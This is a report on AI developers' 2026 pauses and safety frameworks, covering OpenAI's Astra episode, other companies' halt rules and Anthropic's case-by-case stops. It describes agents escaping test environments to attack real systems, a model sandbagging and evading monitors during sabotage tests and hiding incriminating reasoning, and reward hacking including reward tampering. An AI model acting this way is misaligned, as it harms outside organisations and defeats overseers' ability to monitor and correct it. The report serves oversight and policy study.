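*OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in July 2026, AI agents OpenAI was testing broke out of a controlled environment and into the systems of Hugging Face and four other services. OpenAI first responded by stopping research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company soon restored a more limited way of running code, then decided workload by workload what could safely resume. The company also paused RL training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.

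On the night of 6 August OpenAI concluded from tests and expert assessments that it "cannot rule out" Critical cyber ability in Astra, which hadn't been part of the July incident. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It paused internal activities involving Astra that didn't yet meet its new security requirements and let the others continue. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration of its plan to delay the release (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*).

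On 18 August OpenAI disclosed the two-week RL pause and said that its largest planned RL run was still on hold. Many other Astra workloads were waiting to move to more secure environments, with priority given to safety research. Smaller training runs, other research and product work continued.

OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. It revealed this on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026), where it also declared that Astra had reached Critical and that its safeguards were good enough for release. Some smaller experimental runs remained on hold.

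OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that a limited group of organisations would get the model first, and paying customers and developers within days. OpenAI restricted the strongest cyber functions to a small group of trusted testers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI admitted these limits would also block some legitimate cyber defence work.

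OpenAI deserves some credit for declaring the threshold met. Astra scored perfectly on a test of writing exploits for known flaws, and it discovered two unknown flaws during a newer test. Working with experts, it also found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks. That is strong evidence of ability, but the first description of Critical refers to "many" systems and flaws "of all severity levels". A company determined to avoid the label could have argued that Astra hadn't shown that much.

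### What the framework required, and what followed the incident

The two-week pause, the best-known part of this episode, probably wasn't a response to Astra reaching a threshold. On 1 September OpenAI said it had paused after the Hugging Face incident to make its training systems more secure. It hasn't published the exact dates, but if the pause began when OpenAI disclosed the incident on 21 July, it would have ended around 4 August, before the finding about Astra. Earlier in the week of that finding, Michael Dalton, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, said at a security conference that the company had started "consciously slowing down research to enhance security".

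OpenAI's explanations don't clearly separate the two causes. On 18 August, OpenAI gave both the incident and the evidence about Astra as reasons for slowing down. It also told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically" (Forlini).

On 7 August, OpenAI paused the Astra work that fell short of the new requirements and added monitoring. These steps follow most clearly from the framework. The long hold on the largest RL run is also consistent with it. That run was for future versions of Astra, which OpenAI could expect to be at least as capable, and the framework calls for extra safeguards on models that OpenAI forecasts will reach Critical as well as on those that already have.

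OpenAI never halted all development, even of Astra. Some Astra training met the new requirements on 18 August and was allowed to continue. Whether this broke the rule depends on how literally one reads "halt further development". On a strict reading, OpenAI should have stopped all Astra training from the time the model reached Critical until the new standard existed. On a looser reading, OpenAI only had to stop work that lacked Critical-level safeguards.

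The looser reading is more practical, because some of the work OpenAI would otherwise have to stop is research on making the model safe. It also fits the instruction to be targeted. But it makes the promise much weaker than it sounds, and OpenAI could have written "halt development that lacks adequate safeguards" if it meant that.

OpenAI could also argue that the rule didn't yet apply. On 7 August it found that Astra *might* be Critical, and it didn't say that Astra *was* Critical until 1 September, four days after restarting the large run. OpenAI therefore never had a model that it had formally declared Critical while waiting for a standard to be written. This argument is correct about the formal sequence but not very convincing, because OpenAI said in its May policy that it had treated earlier models as crossing a threshold when it couldn't rule that out.

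### Did OpenAI write the standard first?

By 18 August, OpenAI had defined stronger rules for isolating research workloads from the internet and from each other, but it was still implementing them. It says it restarted the large run only after its new safety and security requirements were in place. If those requirements meet a Critical standard, OpenAI had specified its safeguards in time.

OpenAI described the main measures in blog posts, which is more than many companies would do, but it didn't publish them as a standard. Readers can't use the posts to check whether a particular training run complies. OpenAI also hasn't said who approved the restart, or whether the Safety and Security Committee, which has formally delayed other models, reviewed it.

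In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but it declared Astra Critical without having done so. Although the statement was weaker than a promise, the update was the natural place to set the Critical standard. Without it, OpenAI had to work out the standard in a few weeks, with a finished model waiting for release and a large training run on hold.

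Not For Private Gain's main criticism is that OpenAI was improvising safeguards "at the moment of need", when the framework was meant to have them ready. OpenAI had also committed to reviewing the framework at least once a year. By September 2026 the text was 17 months old and didn't reflect the company's restructuring or the committee's power to stop a release. The coalition credits OpenAI with recognising the problem in August, but objects that it took a serious incident.

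### The new safeguards and their cost

Much of OpenAI's case for continuing depends on monitoring. Small detectors check a model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to more powerful AI systems, which examine the model's actions and written reasoning. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. If the alert involves a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have another 30 minutes to establish that it's a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity.

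This is a better stopping rule than the one in the framework. It sets a deadline, specifies what stops, and requires staff to stop if they are unsure. But it applies only to individual runs, and outsiders can't see the alerts.

OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing used for the inference (running a model, as opposed to updating it) that it monitors. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, calls this "a fifth of the machine", which overstates it because the 20 percent applies only to monitored inference. If that inference is 30 percent of everything OpenAI runs, the monitors add about 6 percent to the company's total. OpenAI hasn't published the real share, and it says the overhead varies a lot between workloads. Still, this is a significant ongoing use of computing for a company that is short of chips,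 and it is better evidence of commitment than a statement of principle.

OpenAI hadn't been monitoring the evaluations involved in the July incident. Constantin reported that Pachocki, the chief scientist, said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do. The same mistake could make the framework fail, because OpenAI applies its strictest safeguards to the models it believes are most dangerous. If it underestimates a model, it may neither declare the threshold met nor monitor the model closely.

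The evidence on Astra's safety is mixed. Astra refused 91.5 percent of a set of attempts to get forbidden cyber help, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also built a test, based on the July incident, in which models could attack the surrounding systems instead of solving a very hard task. Sol tried to do so in 56 percent of runs, and Astra never did.

But Astra is also harder to monitor. In its *Safety overview* (2026), published on release day, OpenAI acknowledged that Astra has more control over its written reasoning than Sol does and is less likely to reveal incriminating information there. When testers told it to avoid detection, it could underperform on purpose without the monitors noticing, and it sometimes got past them during sabotage tasks. OpenAI pointed out that most of these results came from tests in which it had instructed the model to evade monitoring,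 and that Astra breaks fewer safety restrictions overall. This is more reassuring about Astra's usual behaviour than about the safeguards, because OpenAI added monitoring partly in case a model's usual behaviour turned out to be misleading.

### How people judged the pause

Altman presented the pause as OpenAI keeping its word. He wrote that "we always said we would take action" if abilities outstripped safety and alignment, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*. He also said the company's unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment", something chief executives rarely volunteer shortly before a launch.

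Toner, the former OpenAI director, called the pause a positive sign. In her view, pacing means that developers give themselves "enough time" to reach a reasonable standard of safety, whether by choice or because they have to, rather than delaying for a fixed period. By that measure, a three-week hold could be better than a six-month one if OpenAI used the time to fix the problem, but OpenAI also decides how much time is enough.

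Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, thought that OpenAI was making a legitimate effort and that more of its researchers would have left without a pause. He added that how long such efforts last depends on market pressure and on how hard it is to verify a model's alignment from inside the company.

The contrast with Anthropic is also to OpenAI's credit. Anthropic's August Risk Report, published days before OpenAI disclosed its pause, concluded that Anthropic didn't need to pause. But Axios noted that "neither is stopping", and the Astra pause was quite small. OpenAI held back its largest run for some weeks, continued with smaller ones, and released the model less than a month after its first warning. Still, the pause delayed expensive work and was, according to Forlini, the first time OpenAI had paused any part of its development over safety concerns. The framework seems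 to have influenced OpenAI's actions, though the company didn't follow its wording very closely.

### Safety cases before training

On 28 September, the day the press reported that OpenAI had shelved a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, the company proposed a stricter approach. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. Ideally this would be a safety case, a detailed argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable, of the kind the aviation and nuclear industries use.

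Under the Preparedness Framework, training continues unless OpenAI finds that a model has, or might have, crossed a threshold. If OpenAI had to make a safety case first, a missing or unconvincing argument would be enough to stop a run. This would put the burden of proof where Anthropic's 2024 policy had it.

The proposal would also help with the testing schedule, because it applies to training and not only to models that OpenAI is about to release. But a safety case is only as reliable as the people who review it, and a company that writes and approves its own can convince itself that a weak one is sound. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that they may be hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aircraft, since each new level of ability brings unpredicted behaviour. For now it has offered early guidelines on technical safeguards, operations and the investigation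 of incidents, but it hasn't promised to stop a training run that lacks a safety case.

OpenAI said in September that it was working on a framework to codify these practices. In November it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, an overview of its safeguards at each stage from research to release, but it doesn't appear to have issued a new version of the Preparedness Framework by early December 2026. The April 2025 version, which has no Critical standard, therefore still applies to the models after Astra.

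## The Seoul pledge and the policies of Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and others

Anthropic and OpenAI published their first scaling policies in 2023 without an outside deadline. Most other developers wrote theirs after signing the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, voluntary promises that the British and South Korean governments announced at an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists the sixteen original signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu.ai. More companies had joined by February 2025.

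### What the signatories promised

The companies pledged that, in the most extreme circumstances, they would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they couldn't keep its risks below certain thresholds, according to The Star's *16 top AI firms make new safety commitments at Seoul summit* (2024). On its face, this is one of the strongest stopping conditions any developer has accepted, because it covers training as well as release and makes no exception for a company whose rivals carry on.

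But each company chooses its own thresholds. According to *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, a summary by the law firm Freshfields, a signatory's published policy would set out the level at which the company itself considers a risk "intolerable".

Suppose a model raises the chance that a science graduate could make and release a known biological weapon from 1 percent to 6 percent. Microsoft's policy classes "meaningful uplift" to such a person as a high risk, and a sixfold increase probably qualifies. Amazon's threshold is a model that would let a non-expert "reliably" produce and deploy such a weapon, and a 6 percent chance of success isn't reliable. Microsoft would then have to add safeguards or stop, while Amazon could release the same model unchanged, and both would be keeping the Seoul promise. A company could also raise its threshold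 shortly before a model reached it.

*Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, found that companies' published biological thresholds mostly describe, with slight variations, a model that significantly helps people with limited scientific training to obtain, make or use a biological weapon. The thresholds differ on how much help is too much, which determines when a company would stop.

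Twenty-seven countries agreed at Seoul to develop shared thresholds for severe AI risks, according to the British government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. More than two years later, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon still use their own thresholds.

### Who published, and when

The signatories were supposed to publish their thresholds before the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. Google DeepMind had published a first version four days before the Seoul announcement. Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in February 2025.

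xAI also produced something in time, but not much. xAI's *RMF Draft* (2025), dated the day the summit opened, applied only to "future models not currently in development", so it covered neither the Grok models already in use nor any that xAI was then training. xAI promised an updated version within three months. It took a little over six, and xAI (2025) dated the result 20 August.

METR's *Common Elements* (2025) counted twelve published policies in March 2025, and METR still counted twelve in December. One was from Nvidia, which wasn't an original signatory, so at least five of the sixteen original signatories were missing from the March list, including Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai). The *AI Safety Index* (2026), a set of safety grades from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks, found in July 2026 that neither company had a published policy. Both had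 promised not to build a model that exceeds their thresholds, but they hadn't disclosed what those thresholds are.

### The current wording

Five signatories besides OpenAI and Anthropic have detailed policies that address stopping. The current versions are Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026), Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* (April 2026), xAI's policy (June 2026), Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (February 2026) and Amazon's policy (February 2025). Microsoft's policy shares its title with one of OpenAI's, and Amazon's doesn't appear to have a newer version.

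| Developer | Trigger | Judge | What stops | Main exits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | A model reaches a critical capability level and the remaining risk isn't "acceptable" | An unnamed "appropriate governance function" | Outside release, and for models that speed up AI research, risky internal uses too. Further development stops only if security is inadequate | Security that matches similar models elsewhere; the benefits of publishing the weights; weak safeguards on other companies' models |
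| Meta | Continued development could substantially contribute to a catastrophe, or release would "uniquely enable" one and Meta can't prevent it | Chief AI Officer and Director of Alignment and Risk | Development and deployment | "Acceptable levels" of risk; the word "uniquely" |
| xAI | xAI doesn't determine that a model's risks are acceptable | Nobody named | Development, release "and/or" use | xAI decides what is acceptable; it may limit access instead |
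| Microsoft | A risk it "cannot sufficiently mitigate" | Executive officers or their delegates | Development and deployment | "Sufficiently"; comparison with tools already available |
| Amazon | A model reaches a critical threshold and safeguards can't "appropriately mitigate" the risk | Senior leadership | Public deployment | "Appropriately"; development and internal use continue |

Microsoft makes the plainest promise. If it finds a risk that it can't sufficiently reduce, it "will pause development and deployment" until safeguards can address it. It runs screening tests during and after pre-training, after post-training and before release, and takes a closer look at any model that does well on them.

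Microsoft's promise to pause mainly covers models it builds itself. The screening extends to other companies' models only when Microsoft retrains them using more than a third of the computing that went into the original. If Microsoft sold a dangerous OpenAI model to its cloud customers unchanged, the pause probably wouldn't apply.

Microsoft may also struggle to keep to one of its thresholds. A model counts as high risk for autonomy if it can complete "the vast majority of coding tasks at the level of expert humans". After adding safeguards, Microsoft has to retest the model to confirm that its capabilities rate medium or lower, which for autonomy means a few hours' worth of human work. Read literally, this would prevent Microsoft from releasing its own first-rate coding agent. Microsoft seems more likely to reinterpret or rewrite the threshold than to give up such a product.

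Amazon signed the Seoul pledge not to "develop or deploy", but its own policy promises only not to deploy. The difference matters most for automated AI research, where Amazon's threshold is a model that can replace human researchers and fully automate the development of dangerous frontier models. The main danger from such a model would come from Amazon's own use of it, and Amazon could keep using it internally without breaking the policy.

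#### "Stop" and "proceed only if"

In the earlier version of its framework, which AGORA archived as *Meta Frontier AI Framework (Version 1.1)*, Meta wrote that if a model reached the critical threshold and the company couldn't reduce the risk, "we will stop development" and apply the measures listed in a table. The April 2026 version keeps the sentence but drops the words about stopping. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) announced that version as "significantly updated and more rigorous".

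The change is smaller than it looks. Meta now promises to continue developing a critical model only if safeguards bring its risk down to moderate or lower, which implies that it will stop if they don't. The trigger, which used to depend on a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, now also covers a model whose continued development could "substantially contribute" to one. But Meta words the condition for continuing development differently in its table of thresholds, where the risks need only be "within acceptable levels". That is vaguer than "moderate or lower" and easier to satisfy.

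xAI has moved from numbers toward general language. Its draft and its August 2025 version both promised to outline quantitative thresholds, as did the December 2025 version, in which xAI (2025) said it was complying with California's new law. The June 2026 version contains no numerical thresholds. It refers to "risk tiers" without describing them, and says that xAI will proceed only if it determines that the risks are acceptable. It then lists some measures xAI may take to make sure of this, such as limiting features to trusted partners or repeating the risk assessment. Stopping isn't on the list.

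#### Google DeepMind and the security of other companies

Google DeepMind's policy is based on critical capability levels, at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Its tests use "alert thresholds" set somewhat below these levels to give the company warning. If a model reaches an alert threshold but Google DeepMind judges that the model is still far from the critical level and that its risks are acceptable, the company may move the threshold. This is reasonable if the threshold was too sensitive, but a company could also do it to avoid concluding that its model is close to the critical level.

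When a model reaches a critical level for misuse, Google DeepMind must reduce the risk of harm to an acceptable level before releasing it, but doesn't have to do so before using the model internally or developing it further. Only inadequate security against theft or tampering can stop development. The company recommends a security level for each threshold, but it can go ahead with less if it judges its security adequate, for example because other developers protect similar models to the same degree.

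This exit could keep a whole industry below the recommended standard. The highest threshold is a model that can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost. For such a model, Google DeepMind recommends security level 4 on a scale from the research organisation RAND. Suppose Google DeepMind and two rivals each have such a model but only level 3 security. If all three had this exit, each could justify continuing by citing the other two, and none would ever have to reach level 4.

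Google DeepMind's defence is that strong security at one company has "limited social utility" if thieves can take an equally good model from another. This is partly right but overstated. If each of three companies has an independent 20 percent chance of a theft in a given year, the chance of at least one theft is 1 − 0.8³, or 49 percent. If one company makes its model impossible to steal, the chance falls to 1 − 0.8², or 36 percent. The benefit would be smaller if thieves put more effort into the other two companies, but it would disappear only if that effort raised the chance back to 49 percent.

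The April 2026 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* did tighten the wording of its conditions for accepting a risk. The 2025 version introduced them with "if, for example", which left room for other, unstated grounds, while the new version says only "if".

The update did less to clarify who decides. Its new governance section is a single paragraph about legal, compliance and safety reviews, and names no person or committee. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a critique that welcomes the update overall, calls this section thin and objects that the policy still relies on internal judgement. Meta's policy, by contrast, names two jobs, so outsiders at least know whom to ask.

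#### Dangerous compared with what?

The policies also use different baselines to measure how much a model helps an attacker. Google DeepMind compares its models with a world without generative AI, and Meta's baseline similarly excludes general-purpose AI. Microsoft considers how much a model adds to tools people can already get, including models whose weights anyone can download.

The model that raises a graduate's chance of success from 1 percent to 6 percent adds 5 percentage points compared with a world without AI. If a free model from another company already raises the chance to 5 percent, the new model adds only 1 point on Microsoft's comparison. Microsoft's trigger therefore becomes harder to reach as free models improve, even if the new model would be just as useful to a terrorist.

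Google DeepMind considers other companies' models at a later stage, when it decides whether a release is acceptable. It can then take into account that a similarly capable public model has weaker safeguards. OpenAI has a comparable exception but must publicly acknowledge using it. Google DeepMind doesn't have to, so outsiders might never learn that a rival's weaker safeguards had changed its decision.

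### One threshold, step by step

Meta's threshold for cyberattacks concerns whether a model could help someone break into a typically defended organisation, or find and exploit serious unknown flaws in popular software. Meta gives numbers for part of this threshold.

Testing starts with simple challenges, such as breaking into one poorly defended computer. The model gets ten independent attempts at each, without hints, and Meta measures the share of challenges it solves at least once. If the model scores below 75 percent in every category, its risk is "moderate or lower" and testing can end.

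This alarm is sensitive. A model with a 13 percent chance of solving a given challenge on each attempt has about a 75 percent chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts (1 − 0.87¹⁰). A model that fails seven attempts in eight can therefore come close to setting off the alarm. That makes sense for a screening test, since a real attacker can also try more than once.

Once a model reaches 75 percent in any category, Meta provisionally rates it "high" and won't go ahead with the planned deployment until harder tests are complete. (One sentence in the policy has this backwards and sends models that score *below* the threshold on to the harder tests, but the surrounding text makes the intention clear.)

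Meta gives two examples of results in the harder tests that would confirm the "high" rating:

- The model completes at least one attack on a realistic company network from start to finish, within ten attempts and without setting off any standard defences.
- The model produces working code that exploits a critical flaw in popular real software, where an attack could plausibly cause widespread casualties or significant financial loss.

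Meta describes the standard as "reliable and consistent success", but a single success would satisfy either example. Suppose Meta has five network challenges and the model has a 2 percent chance of success on each attempt. Over fifty attempts, it has about a 64 percent chance (1 − 0.98⁵⁰) of succeeding at least once. This model would probably be rated high under the "at least one" wording, although it clearly shouldn't be under the "reliable" wording.

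The Future of Life Institute says Anthropic's Mythos found thousands of unknown flaws across virtually every major operating system and browser, and wrote working attacks for as little as $50 a run. A comparable Meta model would count as "high" on the second example alone.

Even so, a "high" rating only prevents Meta from releasing the model until safeguards have reduced the risk to moderate or lower. Meta stops development only if it rates the model "critical", a level for which it gives no numbers. It must judge either that continued development could itself substantially contribute to a catastrophe, or that releasing the model would make possible an attack that nothing else does and that no available safeguard would prevent.

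The most convincing evidence of danger during development would be a Meta model attacking real systems during training or testing, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. Evidence for the other route would have to show both that the model was powerful and that its safeguards had failed. Testers might show, for example, that they could get past every filter Meta had planned and carry out an attack that nobody could manage with other tools. Even then, Meta could limit the release so that the safeguards worked, and the model would no longer be critical on that ground.

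Meta gives numbers for the "high" level but not for "critical", the level at which it would halt. An outsider with all of Meta's test results could check fairly well whether a model was "high", but would have to rely on Meta's judgement about whether it was "critical".

Meta also gives an example of the safeguards it would require for biological weapons. Among other conditions for release, a model must refuse or answer safely at least 80 percent of the time on one set of dangerous questions, and at least 40 percent of the time under a typical range of attempts to get around its safeguards. A few unsafe answers aren't enough to make a weapon, and Meta says it may demand more where the risk is greater, but a model could apparently meet this condition while answering unsafely in up to 60 percent of cases under attack.

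### Has any of these companies declared a halt?

None of the five appears to have announced that a model reached a threshold requiring the company to stop development. They may not have built such a model, as all but Google DeepMind have usually not been at the very front of the field. It's also hard to think of a test result that would force Google DeepMind or Amazon to halt development, since Google DeepMind's policy allows a halt only for security reasons and Amazon's never requires one.

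Their disclosure rules would also make a halt easy to miss. Amazon promises to publish safety results "in connection with the launch" of a model, and Meta's main safety reports accompany a release. If a company abandoned a model during training, it might never publish a report on it. Meta does promise to give the authorities, "as appropriate", a summary of the risks from its internal models. Google DeepMind "aims" to tell governments if a model poses a serious risk that the company hasn't dealt with, but it doesn't promise to tell the public.

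### How outsiders grade the policies

METR compares scaling policies without grading them. In March 2025, it checked nine newer policies for the components it had found in three early ones, such as capability thresholds and security for model weights. This is useful for seeing what a policy leaves out, but two companies can mean very different things by the same component. Amazon and Microsoft both have capability thresholds, but only Microsoft promises to pause development when it can't make a model safe.

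The Future of Life Institute does give grades. For its July 2026 index, it collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, sorted it into 37 indicators in six areas, and asked seven outside experts to grade the areas they knew about. The experts could weigh the indicators as they liked, and the institute averaged their grades. For safety frameworks, the results were:

| Company | Grade for safety framework |
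|---|---|
| Anthropic | B− |
| OpenAI | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C |
| Meta | C− |
| xAI | D |
| Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud | D− |
| DeepSeek, Mistral | F |

These grades are weak evidence of whether a company would stop. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally in February but still came first in July, because the experts also gave credit for detailed definitions, risk tiers and outside review. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud scored above zero without having a policy. The index leaves out Amazon and Microsoft, although Microsoft's promise to pause is clearer than those of most companies it covers. xAI's grade is for an earlier policy, because the current one came out four weeks after the cutoff for evidence.

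The reviewers concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided promises to pause unilaterally. One reviewer thought Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The criticism fits Google DeepMind's current text, which contains no promise to pause, but it seems somewhat harsh on Meta, given the wider trigger.

The index has other limits, some of which the institute acknowledges. It relies mostly on public information and can't verify what companies say about themselves. Different experts would probably give somewhat different grades. It also contains small errors, such as an overall grade for OpenAI that is C in the table and C+ in the text. The institute also isn't neutral about stopping. It organised a 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence, and one of the index's indicators, outside the safety frameworks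 area, is whether a company has endorsed that statement.

Companies could add to the evidence by answering a survey. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered it, but xAI did not, for the first time since the index began. OpenAI said in its response that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body about serious incidents or dangerous capabilities.

SaferAI, a nonprofit that publishes its own ratings of these policies, supplied its indicators and underlying evidence for this part of the index, but the institute's experts did the scoring. SaferAI separately assesses how a company identifies risks, measures them, treats them and assigns responsibility for them. This gives companies a clearer idea of what to fix than a single letter grade does, but a policy with a weak rule on stopping can still score well overall.

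The 2025 assessment *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* is more informative about the strength of the promise to halt, because it scored that promise separately. None of its scores were above 50 percent, but those for Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Microsoft are now out of date because all four have since published new versions. Zhu's finding that revisions mostly weaken commitments suggests that the newer versions shouldn't be assumed to be as strong. But counting changes isn't enough to judge a revision. Meta's new policy drops an explicit promise to stop but also widens the trigger, and the net effect depends on how Meta applies these changes.

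### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. According to TensorFeed's *OpenAI Frontier Governance Framework*, it covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations and places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it, or face a fine.

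If a company's framework under SB 53 includes a promise to halt, breaking that promise could be illegal, but the law creates no duty to halt without one. Microsoft revised its policy partly because of SB 53 and left its promise to pause in place, so California may be able to enforce that promise. Amazon never promised to stop developing anything, so the state couldn't bring a case about development based on Amazon's policy. xAI's rule might be enforceable in principle, but the state would have a hard time proving a violation because xAI defines the standard itself and hasn't described it.

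The law also gives companies a reason to promise less, because they can't be fined for breaking a rule that is vague or missing. OpenAI left its halting rule out of the policy it wrote for regulators. This incentive is a drawback of making voluntary promises binding, although without the law a company could break even a clear promise without being fined.

SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary of the law, these incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around its controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, if the behaviour shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. New York gives developers 72 hours to report such incidents. In both states, these rules require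 only a report, so a developer could file one and continue training the model.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to requiring a stop. Companies can follow it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under the code, as quoted in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), signatories must set "clear and measurable thresholds" for acceptable risk and explain how these guide their decisions. They may continue developing, selling or using a model only if they determine that its risks are acceptable. xAI's promise to proceed "only" on that condition closely follows the code's wording.

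A signatory that concluded its model was unacceptably dangerous would therefore have to stop until it had reduced the risk. But the company still sets the threshold and decides whether its model has crossed it, as it does under the Seoul commitments. The main improvement is that the company has to justify the threshold, so a regulator can object that its reasoning is inadequate. xAI's June 2026 policy seems a natural one for a regulator to examine first, because it cites the code repeatedly but gives no measurable thresholds.

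The AI Act also lets the European Commission require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, regardless of what the company itself has found. This power applies to models on the European market, so the Commission could have a dangerous model withdrawn there while the developer continued training the next one elsewhere.

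## Pauses and delays decided case by case

OpenAI's pause over Astra in August 2026 had at least some basis in a written policy. Anthropic and OpenAI made most of their other recent stops by judgement, deciding each one as the problem came up. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), a post of 31 August, treats this as normal. It defines pacing within a company as a series of decisions that put safety ahead of speed when the two conflict. The main cases are these:

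| Stop | How long | What ended it, or would end it | Required by a published condition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February: discards part of Mythos Preview's RL training | Three days of training lost | A return to an earlier copy of the model, with corrected training tasks | No |
| Anthropic, April: freezes changes to its RL environments | About a month | A rebuilt system and fresh checks on every repaired environment | No |
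| Anthropic, April: limits Mythos Preview to selected organisations | About nine weeks | A version with guardrails | No |
| Anthropic, after the July incidents: pauses cyber evaluations and higher-risk RL environments | Up to several weeks, longer for some environments | New monitoring and stronger isolation | No |
| Anthropic, November: postpones pre-training of its next model | At least six weeks | Anthropic's satisfaction with its security and alignment work | No |
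| Anthropic, announced in November: pauses general release of new frontier models | Open-ended | Better misuse filters | No |
| OpenAI, dates unpublished: its safety committee formally asks for two delays | Unpublished | Unpublished | Unknown |
| OpenAI, September: shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Permanent for that version | Later versions built on the same base model | Arguably |

### Faulty training tasks at Anthropic

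Reinforcement learning takes place in environments, each of which combines a task with a way of scoring the result. If the scoring has a loophole, the model may learn to exploit it instead of doing the task. Researchers call this reward hacking.

In February Anthropic noticed that Mythos Preview, still in training, was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks where nobody had mentioned a reviewer. The model had also learned to get a reward meant for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. Anthropic discarded three days of training, went back to a copy of the model saved before these behaviors appeared, and changed the training environments.

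Anthropic replaced its scaling policy that same month, but neither version had a threshold for reward hacking. The rollback is weak evidence that Anthropic will give up much for safety, because a model that addresses imaginary reviewers and hedges every answer is a worse product. A company with no interest in safety might have done the same.

The April freeze was a bigger decision. For about a month, Anthropic allowed no changes to the environments it used in production while it rebuilt the underlying software and the review process. It did this because it was producing environments faster than it could check them, and staff had to decide what to do with each one that its automated monitors flagged. It had also found that some runs had accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning, which it tries hard to avoid because it might teach a model to hide what it is thinking. Anthropic flagged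 more than 10 percent of the environments for problems and put them back only after fixing them. It doesn't describe any halt to training.

A later experiment suggests that the freeze was worthwhile. Anthropic trained a large model on 80 real environments that models had exploited in earlier runs or that reviewers had found exploitable. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment and attacked other organisations' systems. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward, and to give advice on making biological weapons if that would satisfy a grader. The same model before this training did nothing as bad, and neither did several of Anthropic's public models. This is good evidence that faulty environments can make a model dangerous, but weaker evidence of what the freeze prevented, because training on only exploitable environments is much worse than training on a mix in which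 roughly one in ten has a fault.

Anthropic also began a company-wide security drive in April. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict exit criteria before returning to its previous work, and most had done so by early summer. This stop had the most clearly defined restart conditions of any in 2026, though Anthropic's post doesn't list the criteria.

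### After the July incidents

On 30 July Anthropic reported that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents during cybersecurity tests. The tests ran in an outside tester's environment, which had internet access by mistake. On 4 August the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had also taken unauthorised actions online, during a test in which the institute had deliberately given it internet access.

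Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of its unreleased models and briefly paused its own. It also paused higher-risk RL environments for several weeks. Before restarting, it built a detector that spots a model trying to escape a test, blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. It asked outside testers to commit to practices such as cutting off internet access by default and telling the model explicitly what is off limits. By 31 August, outside and internal evaluations and most RL training had resumed, but some high-risk environments remained paused until they had a manual review or a better detector.

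*Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic had paused "training of unreleased models" for several weeks. Anthropic said it had paused only the riskier environments, so the quoted phrase makes the pause sound larger than it was. The company gave no figure for how much training that involved.

Anthropic held back some of its training in the same month that its Risk Report found no duty to delay anything, so the scaling policy seems to have played no part in that decision.

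### Mythos Preview

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in early April, it gave access only to selected organisations because of the model's hacking ability. Its scaling policy didn't require this, because the policy's promises to delay concern models that speed up AI research. The restriction is probably the best example of judgement working well, because Anthropic held the model back despite the gap in its policy.

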